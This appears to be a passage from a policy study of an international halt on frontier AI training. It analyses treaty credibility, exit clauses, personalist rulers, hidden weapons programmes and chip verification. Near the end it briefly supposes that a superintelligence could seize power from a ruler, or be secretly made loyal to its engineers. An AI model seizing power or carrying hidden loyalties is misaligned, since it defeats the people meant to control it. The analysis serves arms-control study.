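The discussion of audience costs did not explain why voters would punish a leader for breaking an agreement they wanted broken. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) offer an answer that starts from how other countries respond to the breach.

The analysis uses the prisoners' dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, in which two countries decide each round whether to keep a promise. A country gets T if it cheats while the other keeps its promise, R if both keep their promises, P if both cheat, and S if it alone keeps its promise. T is the largest payoff and S the smallest. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures patience, meaning how much a payoff next round is worth compared with the same payoff now.

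Suppose first that a cheated country never cooperates again. Cheating earns T once and P in every later round, while keeping the promise earns R in every round. Keeping it is better if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, δ must be at least 0.5.

Suppose that the cheated country refuses to cooperate only with the leader who cheated. The cheating country's citizens can restore cooperation by removing that leader, which is worthwhile for them if their loss from the removal is no more than δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). A leader who cheats then loses office. If each round in office is worth V to the leader, cooperating is the better choice when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T + V − R). With V at 10, the minimum patience, δ, falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

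In this model, replaceable leaders are more trustworthy because they have more to lose by cheating. Even if voters like what the cheating gained, they do better by replacing the leader with someone the other side will deal with. This avoids part of Snyder and Borghard's objection, since voters don't need to care about consistency.

The figure of 0.09 is too favorable, though. Citizens that impatient would put little value on future cooperation. By the same formulas, they would remove a leader only if they lost 0.1 or less by doing so. Voters lose little by removing a leader in an election, but a party that likes its president for other reasons may consider even a small loss too great.

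McGillivray and Smith's main example is Jordan. The Gulf states cut economic ties with it after the 1991 Gulf War because King Hussein had not enforced sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, although Jordanian policy had hardly changed. The quarrel had lasted eight years because nobody could easily remove the king. Their book *Punishing the Prince* (2008) also applies the theory to sovereign debt, trade, sanctions and crisis bargaining.

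The theory fits a halt less well than it fits trade or aid. The extra trust appears only if both leaders are replaceable. If one is not, the patience required goes back to 0.5, so in this model American elections would add nothing to a bargain with a ruler who cannot be removed. A second-term American president has no re-election to lose either, although the president's party still has elections to lose. The temptation to cheat could also be very large. If T rises from 4 to 10 in the example, the patience required becomes 0.875 under ordinary punishment and 0.41 when punishment falls on a replaceable leader.

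The model's most important assumption is that a new leader can restore what the previous one broke. Voters could remove a president who abandoned a halt, but the AI models trained in the meantime would still exist.

Partners may not give a new government a fresh start after its predecessor abandons an agreement. When Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the nuclear deal with Iran, the Iranians asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials said they could not give one.

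### Exit clauses and the electoral calendar

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) observed that clauses letting members leave are widespread in treaties. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) treats such a clause as insurance: governments sign more readily if they can leave lawfully when circumstances change. A long notice period discourages sudden, opportunistic exits because it gives the other members time to respond. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock and colleagues, 2020) cites this argument for environmental treaties, where each member gains by letting the others do the work.

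Democracies have particular reason to want an easy exit, since they can't be sure what their next government will prefer. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) examined 2,536 treaties in which pairs of states promise to protect each other's investors. For each treaty, Huikuri and Shim worked out how long a state would remain bound if it gave notice the day after ratification. When the country exporting capital was a democracy, this period was longer the less democratic its partner was. They conclude that democracies give up some of their own freedom to bind a partner they trust less. By the same reasoning, American negotiators might accept a stricter exit clause with China than with Britain. But exporters of capital usually had more bargaining power in these negotiations, and the United States would have no such advantage over China.

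Finke's proposal, the most specific for AI, is a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the computing limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

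Any five-year term contains at least one American presidential election. If the agreement took effect in the middle of 2029, whoever won in November 2032 would decide in the middle of 2034 whether to continue it. An election also determined who would decide the future of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its ten-year term was to end on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after Biden's inauguration. The Trump administration had held out for a broader deal. Biden agreed to a five-year extension, which took effect two days before the deadline. If Trump had won the election, the treaty might well have lapsed.

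A fixed term also makes vetoes a threat to the agreement rather than a protection. An open-ended agreement continues when politicians are deadlocked, but one with an end date lapses if anyone whose consent is needed for an extension does nothing. If the parties to Finke's agreement never settled on conditions and extended the halt two years at a time, they would have to agree thirteen times for it to last thirty years. Finke hopes they would settle on conditions early, after which the limits could stay in place until researchers had met them.

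The four months' notice that Finke recommends is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. A president who gave notice on inauguration day in January could take the country out in May. Negotiators who wanted voters to have a say before an exit took effect would need a much longer notice period. Two years would always include a congressional election, and four years would always include a presidential one. But four years is twelve times as long as Finke recommends, and members would be bound for all of it even if an outside country began to catch up.

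If no country outside the treaty could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without such a clause unless the members meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A president could still pull out, but would be openly violating the treaty.

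Negotiators could also include two ways to withdraw, one with a few months' notice if an outsider was catching up and one with several years' notice for any other reason. A president who disliked the halt would then try to use the faster exit. The usual "extraordinary events" clause lets each state judge for itself whether they have occurred, so to prevent misuse, somebody else would have to confirm that an outsider really was catching up. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the natural body to do this would answer to a council on which the United States and China each have a veto.

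## Commitments that depend on a single ruler

Audience costs, vetoes and exit clauses restrain a leader only if somebody can act when the leader ignores them. Under a personalist ruler nobody can, so other countries can rely on the ruler's promise only as long as the ruler benefits from keeping it.

### A promise nobody else can enforce

Suppose a party-based government and a personalist ruler have both signed a halt, and each leader later considers a forbidden training run. The party leader needs the cooperation of colleagues who run ministries, provinces and the army. Some of them would suffer if sanctions followed, and they can say so without risking their lives. If the run turns out badly, they can replace the leader, as Soviet officials replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The plotters acted only once they were sure that the KGB, the Soviet security service, and majorities in the party's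 leading bodies supported them. Nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards.

Officials under a personalist ruler have much less chance of punishing the ruler for breaking a treaty. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of a study of nuclear weapons programmes, describes how such rulers protect themselves. They set several security forces to spy on one another, give high office to relatives or to people with no following of their own, and involve officials in the regime's atrocities so that those officials would fall with it. This leaves officials with neither the means nor much reason to act against the ruler over a broken treaty.

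Fear also distorts what subordinates tell a ruler. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes from documents and interviews. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), she reports that the heads of Iraq's programme hid major failures and delays from Saddam Hussein. Saddam knew they were not telling him everything, but he had no institution able to audit the scientists. A ruler deciding whether to stay in a halt would depend on people in a similar position to say how far foreign laboratories had got and whether the country's own engineers could control the systems they wanted to build.

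A halt could also benefit a country but hurt its ruler, and personalist rulers can put their own survival first. The draft halt relies on sanctions as its first response to a violation, but Way and Weeks point out that foreign condemnation can help such rulers by letting them blame outsiders for the country's problems. Escribà-Folch and Wright, whose work they cite, found however that sanctions destabilised personalist rulers more than party or military ones, perhaps because personalist rulers need foreign money to buy loyalty. Way and Weeks suspect a selection effect, since other autocracies may risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home.

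Policy under such a ruler can reverse within days. Saddam himself negotiated the 1975 Algiers Agreement, which settled Iraq's border with Iran, when he was Iraq's second most powerful man. Iran had changed a great deal by 17 September 1980, when Saddam, by then president, declared the agreement void. He invaded Iran five days later.

### Which autocrats face an audience at home

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that the elite around a dictator can impose audience costs, and that the usual view that these costs are higher in democracies overlooks this. Members of the elite must be willing and able to work together to punish a broken commitment, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. Ordinary citizens and a free press aren't necessary, since a leader can hardly hide a humiliating retreat from colleagues.

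Weeks used military disputes between 1946 and 1999 to test whether threats from some kinds of regime are more credible than others. She measured how often the target of a threat responded with military action of its own, reasoning that targets should resist less if they believe the threat. After allowing for military power, distance and the issue in dispute, she estimated that targets would resist about 27 per cent of threats from democracies and about the same share from party-based autocracies, compared with about 37 per cent for military regimes and 48 per cent for personalist ones. The figure for new democracies was 44 per cent, which she attributed to foreigners not yet knowing whether the new rules would hold.

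The numbers concern threats, and Snyder and Borghard's doubts about audience costs apply here too. Targets might resist personalist rulers for other reasons, such as believing that the rulers' armies are weak. Weeks checked for this and found that relative military strength only weakly predicted resistance among the other regimes.

Party elites may also be cautious about what their leaders do abroad. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) compares how often different kinds of autocracy start military conflicts, and finds that civilian regimes with a powerful elite were no more belligerent overall than democracies. In military juntas, the people who can hold the leader to account are officers, who are readier than civilians to use force. In personalist regimes, nobody can effectively hold the leader to account, and in Weeks's view these regimes also tend to bring to power people more inclined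 to use force. A roundtable published by the scholarly forum ISSF notes that Weeks generally puts China after 1976 among the constrained civilian regimes, though Xi Jinping has since concentrated considerable power.

Other evidence restores some of democracies' advantage. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates audience costs from how states behave in disputes, and finds that these costs depend on regime type and also on whether a state has a free press and rules for appointing and removing the executive. A ruling party may have such rules but seldom tolerates a free press.

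A party elite also does not punish every kind of breach. Its members might be angry if their leader openly violated the halt and brought sanctions on the country, but quietly approve of a secret laboratory. In a democracy, at least some of the people who learned of such a laboratory would probably oppose it. Audience costs therefore make a party-based autocracy's promise more reliable mainly where its elite wants the promise kept or fears the consequences of being caught.

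Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, examined which autocracies cooperate with other states. They drew on three features that scholars use to explain cooperation among democracies: leaders answer to somebody, they cannot easily change policy, and outsiders can see what they are doing. Party-based regimes tend to have more of these features than personalist ones, and they also cooperated more in records of events between states. Much of the recorded cooperation was everyday diplomacy, which is far less demanding than giving up a powerful technology for decades.

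### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because a government that forgoes them gives up something that might keep it safe. For years, studies found that regime type made little difference to which states tried to build them. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that those studies had two flaws.

The first was to compare democracies with all autocracies together. Suppose that personalist regimes pursue nuclear weapons in 7 per cent of years and all other regimes in 2 per cent. If a quarter of autocratic years are personalist, autocracies as a group pursue them in a little over 3 per cent of years. So few countries have ever tried that this is hard to distinguish from the democracies' 2 per cent.

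The second mistake was to hold constant the number of military disputes a country was in. Personalist rulers get into more disputes than other leaders, and disputes give a country a reason to want the bomb, so comparing only countries with similar numbers of disputes removes part of the effect of personalist rule. Way and Weeks compare this with estimating the effect of education on earnings while holding occupation constant, although education often leads to better-paid occupations. They controlled instead for things a ruler is unlikely to have caused, above all the number of neighbouring states.

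To identify personalist rulers in the years up to 1999, they used eight yes-or-no questions, including whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the politburo merely approved the leader's decisions. This measure depends more on the leader than on the regime, so it counts Stalin and Mao as personalist but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin, who led the same parties. For later years, they used another scholar's update of the regime data.

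Researchers disagree about when some nuclear programmes began and whether others count, so Way and Weeks ran every test on two lists of dates, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke. The table gives the results from their 2012 draft, which covers 1946 to 2009.

| | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
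| Share of years, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit for personalist regimes, relative to others | 5 times | 6 times |
| Risk of starting a programme in a given year, relative to others | 2.5 to 3 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The odds in the third row come from models that also control for military capabilities and wealth, and that exclude countries with economies too small for a nuclear programme. Simpler models gave larger effects. Non-personalist autocracies did not differ significantly from democracies.

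Personalist regimes might spend more years pursuing the bomb only because they are slow at building it, as Libya was for more than three decades. Way and Weeks therefore also looked only at when programmes began (fourth row), and the effect shrank by about half. With 15 to 17 starts in the whole period, coding a few cases differently could change the effect noticeably, and several of these estimates fall short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The main result held when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. It also held when they added the conflict measures they had criticised, which suggests that lumping the autocracies together was the more serious of the two mistakes.

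These results show who tried to build nuclear weapons, whether or not they had promised not to. Stalin and Mao began before any treaty prohibited it, but Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked on nuclear weapons while members of the NPT.

The ruler's history may explain some of this. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied 1,322 leaders in office from 1945 to 2000 and found that those who had taken part in a rebellion were about 6.4 times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that former rebels know how easily governments fall, distrust allies' promises of protection and are used to taking risks. Their analysis controls for regime type, so the tendency of rebels to become dictators does not fully explain the effect. They count Charles de Gaulle among the former rebels. Yukawa found that leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely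 to pursue nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

If a leader's biography matters, it should matter most where nobody can overrule the leader. Other parties to a halt could study the ruler who signed it, but they would know little about a successor thirty years later. Even a familiar biography can mislead, as with Kim Jong Un, who went to school in Switzerland and later greatly expanded North Korea's arsenal.

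### Libya's disarmament and Gaddafi's fall

Muammar Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and ratified the NPT in 1975, but sought nuclear weapons for most of his rule. In the 1990s Libya turned to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold it centrifuges for enriching uranium and, later, a bomb design. In March 2003, as American and British troops prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached Britain about a settlement. That October the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American aircraft were flying out equipment and documents.

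The invasion of Iraq may have hurried Gaddafi into giving up his nuclear programme, but he had been trying to escape sanctions for years. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, he was balancing factions inside the regime and worrying about opposition at home, and he gave up a failing programme as part of a wider reconciliation with the United States and Britain. Being able to decide alone probably helped, because no legislature had to approve the bargain and no opposition party could campaign against it. There was no sign that he restarted the programme in his nearly eight remaining years in power, although the government that replaced him found chemical weapons he had never declared.

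In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO aircraft attacked his army, and in October rebels captured and killed him. The Western governments had not formally promised in 2003 to keep him in power. They intervened because his forces were threatening to crush the uprising in Benghazi. Other rulers could still conclude that a nuclear-armed Gaddafi would have survived. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it.

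By then Saddam Hussein had also been overthrown and executed after his nuclear programme ended. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* argues that this record may give authoritarian leaders a personal reason to keep their nuclear ambitions, and that the United States should try to weaken the association between disarming and being overthrown. That would be hard to do by treaty. A personalist ruler asked to join a halt would want assurance that no later government would help remove him, and elected leaders cannot credibly promise that. George W. Bush and Tony Blair made the bargain with Gaddafi, but Barack Obama and David Cameron later sent aircraft against his forces.

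Gaddafi disarmed while the countries he feared kept their nuclear weapons. A halt improves on Libya's bargain because the United States would give up superintelligence too. But a weak state would still face much stronger conventional forces, and its ruler might see advanced AI as a cheap way to offset that disadvantage.

### North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Kim Il Sung. In March 1993, after international inspectors asked to examine two suspicious sites, it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. Kim died in July 1994, and in October the government of his son, Kim Jong Il, signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. Under the agreement, North Korea would freeze its production of plutonium, which can be used in bombs, in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors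 less suited to producing plutonium.

In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was also secretly working to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day, claiming to have served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty's members have never settled whether that was valid, but it made little practical difference, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Some governments would probably find similar shortcuts around the draft halt's twelve months' notice, leaving negotiators less time to respond than they hope.

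Each of the American exits described earlier followed a change of president. Kim Jong Il, by contrast, led North Korea both when it signed the Agreed Framework and when the agreement collapsed. North Korea's uranium work seems to have begun in the late 1990s, while the Clinton administration was still supplying oil. Kim's long tenure gave the United States somebody to negotiate with, but it did not ensure that North Korea kept its promise.

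American politics had also weakened the agreement. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing and resisted paying for the oil, the reactors fell years behind schedule, and in January 2002 Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". Kim could reasonably doubt that the United States would deliver. The invasion of Iraq gave him another reason to want a bomb, and Way and Weeks believe North Korea sped up its programme after seeing what happened to Saddam.

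North Korea illustrates how few constraints a single ruler can face at home. Kim Jong Il's government spent large sums on nuclear weapons in the 1990s while many of its people were starving. An elected government that did so would probably lose the next election, and a party elite with power over its leader might well have objected.

### When the ruler dies

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) covers 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. Officials who owe their positions to the regime have a strong common interest in agreeing on a successor quickly, and the public often has little warning and no organisation. By contrast, nearly half of all leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime in the data of Geddes and colleagues. That figure includes coups and revolutions, so a ruler's overthrow is a greater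 threat to a halt than a ruler's natural death.

But a regime can survive while its policies change completely. Stalin was content to prolong the Korean War, but he died in March 1953, and by July his successors had accepted an armistice. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, China's leaders had abandoned much of his economic policy. Gamal Abdel Nasser made Egypt the Soviet Union's main Arab partner, but less than two years after his death, his successor, Anwar Sadat, expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers.

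Sadat's own death, by contrast, did not end his policy. He made peace with Israel in 1979, and soldiers who opposed the peace assassinated him in 1981. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty throughout his nearly thirty years in power, longer than most democracies go without a change of governing party. Autocrats can therefore hold a policy steady, in this case partly because Egypt kept benefiting from it. Egypt recovered the Sinai peninsula and received more than a billion dollars of American military aid in most years. Israel could also see Egyptian troops moving in Sinai, and another war would have been dangerous for Mubarak himself.

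The treaty outlasted Mubarak too. After his fall in 2011, Egypt had military rulers, then an elected president from the Muslim Brotherhood and then another general, and all of them kept it. By then the army's budget and equipment depended on American aid, so a powerful institution had its own reasons to keep the peace whoever was president. A halt might survive a succession in the same way if it gave a personalist state's army or security services benefits that withdrawal would end. But the ruler would have to allow this, and personalist rulers try to prevent any institution from acquiring interests separate from their own.

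### Whether such rulers could build frontier AI

A ruler who wants to break a halt also needs people capable of doing it. Hymans (2012) argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that nuclear programmes have become slower and less successful since about 1970 because more of the states attempting them have weak institutions, where political leaders interfere with scientists and undermine their professionalism. By his count, all seven countries that began dedicated bomb projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they took about seventeen.

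Braut-Hegghammer agrees that personalist rulers run such projects badly, but blames poor oversight rather than constant interference. Saddam and Gaddafi had weakened their states so much that they could not supervise the work. Libyan laboratories stood empty because staff disliked the commute or had taken second jobs to supplement their pay. Iraqi scientists pursued the technologies they preferred even when these produced nothing. Both rulers neglected their programmes when wars or domestic opponents distracted them, and neither had a realistic idea of how long a bomb would take. Iraq nevertheless came close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work.

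This incompetence would make some personalist states less dangerous to a halt, but not all personalist states share it. Stalin's Soviet Union was personalist by Way and Weeks's measure, and it tested a bomb four years after the United States. Mao's China needed about nine years to develop one. Both rulers had a large party and bureaucracy beneath them. Way and Weeks distinguish personalism, where one person dominates the state, from the weak, patronage-based state that Hymans describes. A personalist ruler who took over a capable state, with its universities and data centres intact, would be a much greater threat to a halt than a ruler like Gaddafi.

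AI would also be easier than nuclear weapons to obtain ready-made. Libya bought centrifuges from Khan but never got them working on any scale. A ruler who stole or bought a trained model would need only enough chips to run it and a modest number of competent engineers. This is one reason the draft halt puts large clusters of chips under inspection. Training a new frontier model would still require many more chips and people than a country like Gaddafi's Libya could gather.

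### Temptation and fear

In some ways, advanced AI would attract personalist rulers even more than nuclear weapons do. These rulers need military strength but fear their own generals. Saddam Hussein so distrusted his officers that he restricted communication between them, which left Iraqi commanders unable to plan or train properly. Way and Weeks argue that nuclear weapons solve this problem because scientists build them, and scientists cannot easily stage a coup. Advanced AI could go further by replacing some of the soldiers, police and informers. When Egyptians demonstrated against Mubarak in 2011, the army would not fire on the crowds, and he lost power. A ruler with automated weapons and surveillance would depend on fewer people who could refuse to cooperate.

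Superintelligence should also frighten such a ruler more than it frightens an elected leader, because it might take power from him, and he has usually spent years removing anyone able to do that. Even an AI that followed instructions perfectly would obey whoever controlled it, and engineers could secretly make it loyal to themselves. A halt would protect the ruler from both dangers, so he could support it for entirely selfish reasons.

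The draft halt would also leave the ruler most of the tools he needs at home. A police state could keep using existing models to read messages, recognise faces and draw up lists of suspects. Having these tools would make his promise easier to keep, though their use would harm the people he rules. He would mainly give up a possible advantage over foreign enemies, which he would want most when he believed that they were about to attack or that he was about to lose power.

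Whether fear outweighs temptation therefore depends on whether the ruler believes that anyone can control a superintelligence. He will rely on the advice of engineers whose careers, and possibly lives, depend on pleasing him. Like Saddam's scientists, they might hide their failures and tell him they had solved the control problem when they hadn't, and no independent experts would be free to contradict them.

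## Secret programmes and the chance of finding them

A state that breaks a halt in secret leaves the other parties little time to respond. How soon they find out depends partly on whether the state is a democracy or an autocracy.

### How secrets get out

In a democracy, many people whom the government does not control can expose a secret AI project. Legislators who approve its budget can ask what the money is for. A contractor in a payment dispute can bring documents into court. An employee who objects to the work can talk to a reporter, at some risk of prosecution, or move abroad and talk there. Autocracies close off most of these routes but can rarely stop everyone from leaving, so outsiders often learn about their weapons from defectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf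 War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Each of these routes raises the chance that outsiders discover a project in a given year. If that chance is d every year, the project stays hidden for T years with probability (1 − d)^T. The chance of exposure within ten years is therefore 40 per cent if d is 5 per cent, and 89 per cent if d is 20 per cent. Nobody has measured d for either kind of regime, and it may change from year to year, but the example shows how much a modest difference in openness can matter over a decade.

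*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how the chance of a secret getting out depends on the number of people who know it. If each of N people has a small chance p of revealing the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident, the chance that it gets out that year is d = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes's lowest estimate of p, based on American scandals such as the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, is about four in a million. At that rate, the yearly chance of exposure is 0.2 per cent for a team of 500 and reaches 5 per cent only when about 13,000 people know. The true rate may be lower, because the estimate comes only from secrets that got out. It is presumably also lower in countries where people who talk face prison or death.

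Democracies can keep very large secrets in wartime. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet most Americans first heard of it after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet government knew much earlier. It had spies inside the project, and in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

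A nuclear programme usually takes years, so a secret one has time to leak. A state that already had the chips might need a year or less to train a dangerous model. With the two values of d in the example, the chance of exposure within one year is only 5 or 20 per cent. The press and the courts would often be too slow, so a halt would need inspectors in democracies too.

### Two responses to the ban on biological weapons

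In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and ordered the destruction of its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, required its members to do the same, and the Soviet Union was one of the first to join. The convention provided for no inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

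No evidence has emerged that any later president restarted the American biological weapons programme, although the presidency has changed parties eight times since 1969. Smaller lapses came out fairly quickly. CIA officials kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders, and a Senate committee made this public in 1975. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret research on defences against germ weapons, including tests of a model bomb, which some arms-control experts thought the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited.

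The American promise was also easy to keep, because Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that smaller states would copy an American programme cheaply. Few people in Washington see advanced AI that way.

The Soviet programme grew after the convention was signed. In the early 1970s the leadership set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists believed the official story. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and provided the proof. Boris Yeltsin admitted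 to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The Soviet Union of the 1970s was a party-based autocracy, not a personalist one. Leonid Brezhnev shared power with colleagues who had helped him remove Khrushchev and could have removed him too. This check on his power did not protect the Biological Weapons Convention, because the few senior officials who knew about the secret weapons programme supported it. The programme continued under Brezhnev's three successors, and nobody outside the elite was free to investigate. The Soviet case shows that party-based autocracies can also cheat on major arms agreements, as personalist rulers did when they sought nuclear weapons while in the NPT.

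American openness did not convince the Soviet side that the United States was complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he and his colleagues had assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites and found no weapons programme. Under a halt, officials in a closed state who expect every government to behave as theirs does may likewise not believe a democracy's newspapers, and may start cheating because they think the other side already has.

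### Whalers and their records

Whaling allows a more exact comparison, because Soviet whalers kept accurate records of the catches they hid. The International Whaling Commission, founded under a 1946 convention, set limits on catches and protected some species. For decades it relied on members to report their own catches and on inspectors whom each country appointed to its own ships.

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reconstructs the Soviet catch from interviews and formerly secret reports. The illegal catches began in 1948 and continued for three decades. Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed at least 338,336 whales but reported only 185,778. They killed 48,721 humpbacks in those waters and reported 2,710. Soviet ships killed almost 25,000 humpbacks in 1959–61, which forced whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand to close.

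The deception grew out of economic planning. Crews earned a 25 per cent bonus for meeting production targets, and planners largely ignored scientists' warnings when setting them. The inspectors worked for the same ministry as the whalers. According to a 1967 inspection report, the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had strictly followed the rules. Inspectors and engineers removed illegal catches from the data before the ministry sent it abroad, and the government classified the true records and doctoral theses that drew on them.

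The secret had lasted 45 years when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to Yeltsin, described the illegal catches at a scientific conference in November 1993. If d had been 20 per cent, the chance of the Soviet programme staying secret that long would have been less than one in 20,000. Even at 5 per cent it would have been about one in ten, so the true figure for this programme was probably a few per cent or lower. However, a famous secret that lasted unusually long is not a fair sample, and the outside world had less reason to look for illegal whaling than it would have to look for missing chips.

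International observers boarded the factory ships in 1972, seventeen years after Norway first proposed them. The observers made cheating harder but did not end it. Those on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Ivashchenko and colleagues describe officers inviting observers to a cabin for food and vodka while crews brought illegal whales aboard. The draft halt avoids this conflict of interest by having American and Chinese inspectors check each other's sites.

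Japan, a democracy, left the International Whaling Commission openly. It announced its withdrawal in December 2018 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Other governments objected, but they knew what Japan was doing and had six months' warning.

Japanese whalers had also falsified their records for many years, which weakens the contrast between Japan and the Soviet Union. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham 2015) compared the lengths of female sperm whales that the two countries' fleets recorded in the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969. The rules protected any animal shorter than 11.6 metres. In the secret Soviet reports, 6.6 per cent of the females reached that length. The Japanese fleets claimed 97.3 per cent, sometimes in waters where Soviet ships had just been whaling. They reported far fewer females of that length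 once foreign observers were aboard. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko 2016) found the same pattern in the Southern Hemisphere.

Japan's coastal whaling stations also falsified their figures, which came out decades later because retired company staff and biologists had kept the real ones. A former supervisor of American observers at those stations in 1976–86 complained that they were lucky to see even half of the catch arrive. Ivashchenko and colleagues found no evidence that Japan cheated on the Soviet scale or that its top leaders had planned the cheating. Under a halt, a democratic government might similarly keep its own promise while failing to notice, or preferring not to notice, that its companies were breaking the rules.

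### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea joined the NPT in 1975, under a military-backed dictatorship. In 1987 it held its first free presidential election in decades. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) lists undeclared nuclear experiments that scientists at a state institute carried out under both systems. In 1982 they tried to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. In 2000 they used lasers to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Enrichment averaged about 10 per cent and peaked at 77 per cent, not far below the level normally used in a bomb.

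The inspectors found the first clue in 1997, when samples from a reactor site in Seoul contained traces of plutonium that South Korea's declarations did not explain. They asked about it in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the plutonium experiment. It also refused them a visit to its laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that obliged South Korea to declare more and admit inspectors to more places, came into force in February 2004. South Korea acknowledged the plutonium experiment in March, after new samples confirmed the finding, and disclosed the laser work in August, in its first declaration under the protocol.

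The government said it had not known about the experiments and that only the institute's president had authorised the laser work. This may be true, although according to the Arms Control Association, South Korea had a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure. The IAEA's governing board concluded in November 2004 that the failure to report the experiments was a serious concern, but that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and there was no sign the work had continued.

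South Korea hid the laser experiments for four years as a democracy, and the plutonium experiment stayed secret for 22 years, most of them after free elections returned. Inspections did more than journalists to uncover both. About 14 scientists worked on the laser experiments, and by Grimes's formula a group that small would almost never leak its secret. Openness did help reveal an earlier experiment in chemical enrichment. According to The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium*, scientists had published papers on it, and the inspectors asked about it after finding information in open sources.

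### What an AI project reveals

Training a frontier model in any country takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Barnett and Scher expect rival states to have a fairly clear view of each other's AI projects while this remains true, though they warn that it could change.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They think governments could do the first two. Inspectors could watch declared chips in monitored buildings and, if in doubt, have them switched off. New chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If necessary,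 governments could stop production.

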